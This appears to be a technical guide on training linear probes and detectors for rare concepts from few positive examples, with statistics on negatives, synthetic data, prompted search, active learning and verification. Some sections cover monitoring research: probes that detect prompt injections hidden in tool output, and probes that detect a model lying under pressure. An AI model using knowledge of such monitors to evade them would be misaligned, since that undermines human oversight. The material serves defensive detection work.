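Negative examples are much easier to collect than positive ones. A random text is negative 99.99% of the time, so the builder can use thousands of unread texts as negatives with hardly any labelling errors.

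### How much do extra negatives help?

With $m_+$ positives and $m_-$ negatives, the error in the mean-difference direction has covariance

$$\left(\frac{1}{m_+} + \frac{1}{m_-}\right)\Sigma$$

With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the bracket is $2/m_+$. Adding negatives lowers it toward $1/m_+$, the value for a balanced set with twice as many positives. Adding independent negatives to a balanced set therefore helps at most as much as doubling the whole set, and ten negatives per positive already give 90% of that reduction. The table applies this to the worked example with a gap of $6\sigma$ in 3,584 dimensions.

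| Positives | As many negatives | Ten times as many | Unlimited negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Negatives written to match each positive can work much better than random ones. These contrastive pairs beat even an unlimited number of random negatives whenever the correlation within each pair is above 0.5. In the worked example, five pairs with a correlation of 0.9 reach 0.97, while five positives and a million random negatives reach 0.82. Writing five close negatives by hand would therefore be a better use of time than collecting more random ones.

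The limit of one doubling applies to the mean difference, which uses negatives only for their average. A trained probe can also learn from them how activations vary within a class. *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression* (2022) builds on a 2007 result by Owen about what happens when the negatives grow without limit and the positives stay fixed. Logistic regression then depends on the positives only through their average, $\bar h_+$. It chooses the weights $w$ for which reweighting every negative by $e^{w\cdot h}$ moves the negatives' average to $\bar h_+$. If the negatives are Gaussian with mean $\mu_-$ and covariance $\Sigma$, this reweighting shifts their average by $\Sigma w$, so

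$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\left(\bar h_+ - \mu_-\right)$$

This is the whitened mean difference, with the covariance estimated only from negatives. In the earlier example where half the dimensions have a variance of 4 and half have 0.25, the mean difference scores 0.54 with 50 texts of each class. Unlimited negatives raise the score to 0.56, and also using them for whitening raises it to 0.66.

Real probes are a long way from this limit. The number of negatives needed to reach it can grow exponentially with the distance between the average positive and the average negative, measured in standard deviations. With five positives in 3,584 dimensions, sampling error alone makes that distance about 27 standard deviations. Regularisation then strongly influences the probe, as it does with small balanced sets.

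Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proves that when positives are rare, the precision of logistic regression's estimates improves with the number of positives, not with the total number of texts. Wang also shows that discarding most of the negatives loses no precision, provided the rest still far outnumber the positives. Copying the positives to balance the classes adds no information and can make the estimates less precise. These theorems assume a fixed number of dimensions and a growing number of positives, so they are only a rough guide for a probe with five positives and thousands of weights.

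### Which negatives?

Random negatives rarely include the texts most easily confused with the concept, and adding more of them does not fix this. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a language model neuron (a single unit in the network) that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 above 0.95 against random negatives. But paper titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activity. The rest came from section titles, which are so rare among random tokens that they hardly affected the score.

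*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) measured how better negatives affect probes trained to detect prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material a model will read, such as the output of a software tool. The study added two kinds of negatives to standard training data: clean versions of the attacked outputs, and harmless texts that look like attacks. In applications not seen in training, the probe wrongly flagged a median of 6% of the clean versions across six models, compared with 70% for a standard probe. For the harmless look-alikes, the figures were 10% and 94%. Each kind of negative removed a different shortcut, and both were necessary. Adding plain-text positives changed little.

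Reducing false alarms did not always increase the number of attacks caught. When the threshold was set so that 5% of twins set off an alarm, the new probe caught clearly more attacks than the standard one in two of the six models and slightly fewer in two others.

### The experiment with 1 to 150 positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether extra negative examples help on two tasks. For spam, they trained probes on Gemma-2-9b's activations for emails from the Enron collection. For honesty, they used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and MASK, a benchmark that first asks a model neutral questions to learn what it believes and then pressures it to say otherwise. For example, a user might insist that the Eiffel Tower dates from 1905 because their boss says so. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly without pressure, so that a wrong answer under pressure was a lie rather than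 a mistake.

The number of positives ranged from 1 to 150. In the imbalanced version of each experiment, the probes also trained on 1,750 negatives for spam or 340 for honesty. In the balanced version, they trained on as many negatives as positives. The 13 probe designs were linear, sparse autoencoder and cosine-similarity probes, each with four ways of combining tokens, plus an attention probe. Each result is the average of ten random draws, and the test sets were balanced.

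The table gives the change from balanced to imbalanced training, averaged over the five designs with the highest AUROC. Recall is measured at a threshold that allows false alarms on 1% of negatives. The last row gives results for the spam probes on text messages instead of emails.

| Test | AUROC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
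| Spam emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Honesty | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The AUROC gains in the first two rows are about as large as the theory allows for the mean difference in the worked example, and they nearly vanish once there are 50 positives. The recall gain on spam emails also shrinks, but the gain on honesty is slightly larger with 50 to 150 positives than with one to ten. Extra negatives therefore raise AUROC most when positives are fewest, but they do not replace positives. The abstract reports only an average benefit, and not every probe design benefited. Attention probes had a lower AUROC with imbalanced data and often reached high recall with balanced data.

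The results on text messages are mixed at best, possibly because much of what a probe learns from 1,750 ordinary company emails does not apply to text messages. The first two rows are a better guide for a developer whose negatives come from the same traffic the detector will monitor.

Kantamneni and colleagues also varied the class balance across their 113 datasets, but positives always made up at least 5% of the examples, compared with about 0.06% for one positive among 1,751 emails. They tested whether sparse autoencoder probes help when classes are unbalanced and found no average gain at any ratio.

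Tyagi and Heimersheim's closest probe to the mean difference is the cosine-similarity probe, so their results on extra negatives only indirectly support the prediction for the mean difference.

When the spam experiment was repeated on Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion parameters upwards, larger models tended to need fewer positive examples for the same performance. The trend was clearest with one to ten positives, but it was uneven. On text messages, for example, the model with 1.7 billion parameters sometimes beat the one with 4 billion. Each model was probed at a single layer fixed in advance, so the choice of layer may explain part of the trend. Spam is also a simple concept that even small models represent well, so a larger model's advantage on it is weak evidence that a few examples would be enough to detect a subtle kind of misbehaviour.

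### Positives written by a language model

A builder with three real positives can ask a language model to write similar ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o-mini between one and ten real spam emails and told it to write new ones, five at a time, with varied structure. A script rejected any batch that contained duplicates.

The paper reports that doubling the positives this way worked best for the five best probe designs. It raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real positives. The text gives twice the original number as the best amount, but a figure caption gives three times, averaged over all 13 designs. Averaging over different designs may explain the difference, and both amounts are modest. Performance fell at ten and twenty times the original number, most of all for builders who started with very few real emails.

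A simple model shows why there is a best amount of generated text to add. Suppose the generator's style shifts the activations of generated texts by $b$, on average, relative to real positives. If a share $g$ of the positives is generated, the average of all the positives shifts by $gb$. When generated texts bring the total to twice the original number of positives, the shift is $0.5b$. At twenty times the original number, it is $0.95b$. Adding generated texts also reduces the random error more slowly than adding real positives would, since the generated texts imitate the same few originals and repeat whatever was unusual about them.

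The cosine-similarity probe, which depends directly on the two averages, got much worse as generated texts were added, as this model predicts. The mean difference would probably suffer in a similar way, although nobody has measured it here. Sparse autoencoder probes kept improving even at ten and twenty times augmentation. Tyagi and Heimersheim read the generated emails and found some of them highly similar. They also point out that if only a misaligned model could write examples of its own misbehaviour, people could not easily check the quality of those examples.

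Markov and colleagues used generated texts at three stages of building their moderation system. Before they had any data on self-harm, they had GPT-3 write examples from templates that varied the narrator, the kind of text and the writing level, then labelled these to train a first model. For categories that stayed rare after several rounds of collection, they put existing positives in the prompt and sent the new texts to labellers, which helped noticeably. But once they had a large labelled set, adding twice as many generated texts made the model worse. They had assumed the labels for these texts from the prompt without checking them.

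In their tests on hateful content in real traffic, a model trained on about 90,000 public examples had an AUPRC (precision averaged over all levels of recall) of 0.417. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised this to 0.551, and adding 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic raised it to 0.843.

A builder can train a probe without any real positives by using generated text. Abdelwahab and colleagues gave two copies of a language model the definition of a concept. One copy wrote texts that contained the concept, and the other wrote texts that did not. Both texts in each pair followed the same sentence template so that a probe could not tell them apart by structure. A probe trained this way learns the generator's version of the concept, and a builder needs real positives to check whether that version is right.

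### Letting a prompt find the candidates

A language model can also search for real positives. The builder writes a prompt that describes the concept, runs it over a large collection, has people label the texts it flags, and trains a probe on the labels. Suppose the prompt catches 80% of positives and wrongly flags 1% of negatives. If one text in 10,000 is positive, people have to label about 1,260 texts to find ten positives, compared with 100,000 if they sampled at random. The model has to process 125,000 texts, which costs far less than having people read them. The false alarms also supply look-alike negatives that random sampling misses.

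O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues used this kind of search in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) to find users who expected a chatbot to do things it could not, such as open a web page or run code. They ran deliberately permissive prompts for eight such misconceptions over 11,429 conversations about Python. One model flagged 1,712 conversations, and a second, more careful model cut these to 957. The researchers then read the candidates. After they removed duplicates and texts in other languages, 754 remained, and 450 of them contained at least one misconception.

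The gain was largest for the rarest categories. Only five conversations contained an attempt to clear the session with a command, and a random sample of 754 would probably have contained none. O'Brien and colleagues accept that they cannot know how many positives the prompts missed. The prompts found all 12 examples in a small reference set, but the researchers had revised the wording until they did. The search may have missed some, because in their pilot 50 of 500 randomly chosen conversations (10%) seemed to contain a misconception, compared with about 4% found by the search. But the pilot used a longer and looser list of misconceptions, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

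Other prompted searches have missed many relevant items. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) tested prompted models at picking out the papers relevant to a literature review. Averaged over models, one group missed about half of the relevant papers (recall 0.51) and a second missed 59%. Literature screening is a different task from finding a rare concept in chat logs, and a more permissive prompt might have missed fewer. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a prompt has found nearly everything.

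The probe learns only from the examples the prompt finds, so it can miss the kinds of example the prompt misses. Suppose a concept has two equally common kinds of example, each separated from the negatives by $6\sigma$, in directions perpendicular to each other, and the prompt finds only one kind. With plenty of labels, the probe's AUROC is nearly 1 on the kind it trained on and 0.5 on the other, so about 0.75 overall. If the held-out positives were also found by the same prompt, the measured AUROC would be nearly 1.

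The builder can look for missed positives by labelling a random sample of the texts that the prompt rejected. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a literature review, did this with 122 of the 591 records its screen had excluded and found seven eligible ones. The review estimates that it kept 98.6% of the eligible papers its searches returned. This estimate does not cover papers the searches missed.

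For a concept at one in 10,000, the same audit takes far more labels. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives a formal version that audits both sides of the screen. It combines a lower limit on the number of positives among the flagged texts with an upper limit on the number among the rejected ones:

$$\text{recall} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{lower limit on positives found}}{\text{lower limit on positives found} + \text{upper limit on positives missed}}$$

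For example, suppose a prompt flags 10,000 of a million texts, and people label all of them and find 80 positives. They then label 3,000 of the 990,000 rejected texts and find none. At 95% confidence, the rate of positives among the rejected texts could be as high as 0.1%, or 990 missed positives, so they can only be confident that recall is at least about 7%. To show with the same confidence that recall is at least 80%, they would have to label about 148,500 rejected texts and find no positives, which is more than the 100,000 random labels that using the prompt was meant to avoid.

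Widening the search takes less work. A builder can loosen the prompt, use several prompts that describe different kinds of the concept, and collect positives from a source that does not depend on any prompt, such as user complaints. Each of these can find a kind of positive that the first prompt missed, though none is guaranteed to.

### Does further labelling correct a biased start?

After a first search, a builder can use active learning, which means training a detector, using it to choose more texts to label, and repeating. In each round of Markov and colleagues' test, a model scored 500,000 texts from real traffic, and the researchers labelled about 2,000 of them, including random texts, texts with high scores and texts with scores near the threshold. Of the texts chosen this way, 0.67% contained hateful threats, compared with 0.03% of randomly chosen texts. The other categories were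 10 to 21 times as common as in randomly chosen texts.

Markov and colleagues did not test whether the new positives were of the same kinds as the old ones, but Silcock and Löwe (2026) did in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*. Their example is a search for news about contraception with the keywords "birth control", which favours articles about Catholic views. The builder cannot correct this bias directly because they don't know what the search missed.

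Their main experiment used social media comments, 1.34% of which were hate speech against a religious group. Every run began with 50 positives, all targeting Muslims, and 50 random negatives. In each of ten rounds, a selection rule chose 100 more comments to label. The researchers trained the final classifier on the resulting 1,100 comments and measured how much hate speech against other religions it caught. The table gives averages over 25 runs for five of the nine rules.

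| How the next comments were chosen | F1 | Recall, Muslims | Recall, other religions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Classifier least certain | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain and varied (BADGE) | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Least like the labelled comments | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Least like the labelled comments, balanced by predicted class | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Choosing the comments the classifier was least certain about did worse than choosing at random. A classifier trained on only one kind of hate speech can be confident that other kinds are harmless, so this rule never selects them for labelling. Choosing the comments least like those already labelled avoided this problem and found 101 new positives, 94 of them about other religions. F1 scores did not show the difference between rules. The best F1 scores of four of the five rules did not differ significantly,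 although those rules' recall on other religions ranged from 0.10 to 0.55.

The bias did not always last. In a second experiment, the researchers combined world news and sport into one rare class and started with positives only from world news. Under every rule except random choice, the classifier still caught 86–91% of the sports articles. Silcock and Löwe suggest that it could already separate these topics well, so a few labelled sports articles were enough. On hate speech, precision stayed below 0.2 under every rule, so even the best classifier raised more than four false alarms for each positive it caught.

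They fine-tuned a small language model instead of training a probe, and their starting sets imitated a keyword search. A prompt's bias is probably less extreme than that of a set limited to one religion. Two other studies come closer to starting from a language model's judgement, but neither measures which kinds of positives are missed. *LAUD* (2025) combined a language model with active learning to sort product names into categories such as coffee and tea. The resulting models did better than zero-shot prompting and models trained on randomly chosen examples.

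*Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a large model's zero-shot predictions to help choose which items people should label. The benefit depended on how accurate those predictions were. On a set of images where the predictions were right 85% of the time, the method reached 86% accuracy after people had labelled a tenth of the data, compared with 78% for the best ordinary active learning. On sentiment in film reviews, where the predictions were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, the method scored 93.9% and ordinary active learning scored 93.8%. A prompt that classifies a concept poorly is therefore not much help in finding examples of it.

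### How many positives does verification take?

Positive examples used to train a detector cannot also show that it works. Suppose a builder holds out ten positives, using them only for the final test, and the detector catches all ten. If its true detection rate were $p$, it would catch all ten with probability $p^{10}$, which is below 5% when $p$ is below $0.05^{1/10}$, or about 0.74. Catching all ten therefore supports only a detection rate of at least about 0.74, at 95% confidence. The table gives the same limit for other numbers of held-out positives.

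| Held-out positives, all caught | Detection rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.90 |
| 59 | 0.95 |
| 299 | 0.99 |

Catching nine of ten positives supports a true detection rate of only 0.61 or higher. AUROC is also imprecise with ten positives. An AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.065 even if the test includes a million negatives.

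If a builder has only ten positives and trains on five, a perfect score on the other five shows only that the detection rate is at least 0.55. Cross-validation tests on all ten, but each test applies to a slightly different detector, so the limits in the table no longer hold exactly. A zero-shot prompt can be tested on all ten positives if nobody consulted them when writing it. O'Brien and colleagues' 12 out of 12 would have shown a detection rate of at least 0.78 if the examples had been held out, but they had tuned the prompts on those 12.

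These limits are also valid only if the held-out positives are a random sample of the positives the detector will encounter. If the same prompt found the training positives and the test positives, catching ten out of ten doesn't show whether the detector catches the kinds of positives that the prompt misses. Positives that the detector itself flagged after deployment are an even worse test, because it caught all of them by definition.

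False alarms are much easier to measure than missed positives, because the builder can run the detector on a million random texts and label a sample of those it flags. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. At that rate, a detector that catches 90% of positives and flags 1% of negatives would flag about 10,000 negatives and 90 positives in a million texts. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would still leave about eleven false alarms for each positive caught, even if the detector caught just as many positives. The builder can set the threshold for a 0.1% false alarm rate using only unlabelled text, but she needs held-out positives to measure how many real cases the detector then misses.
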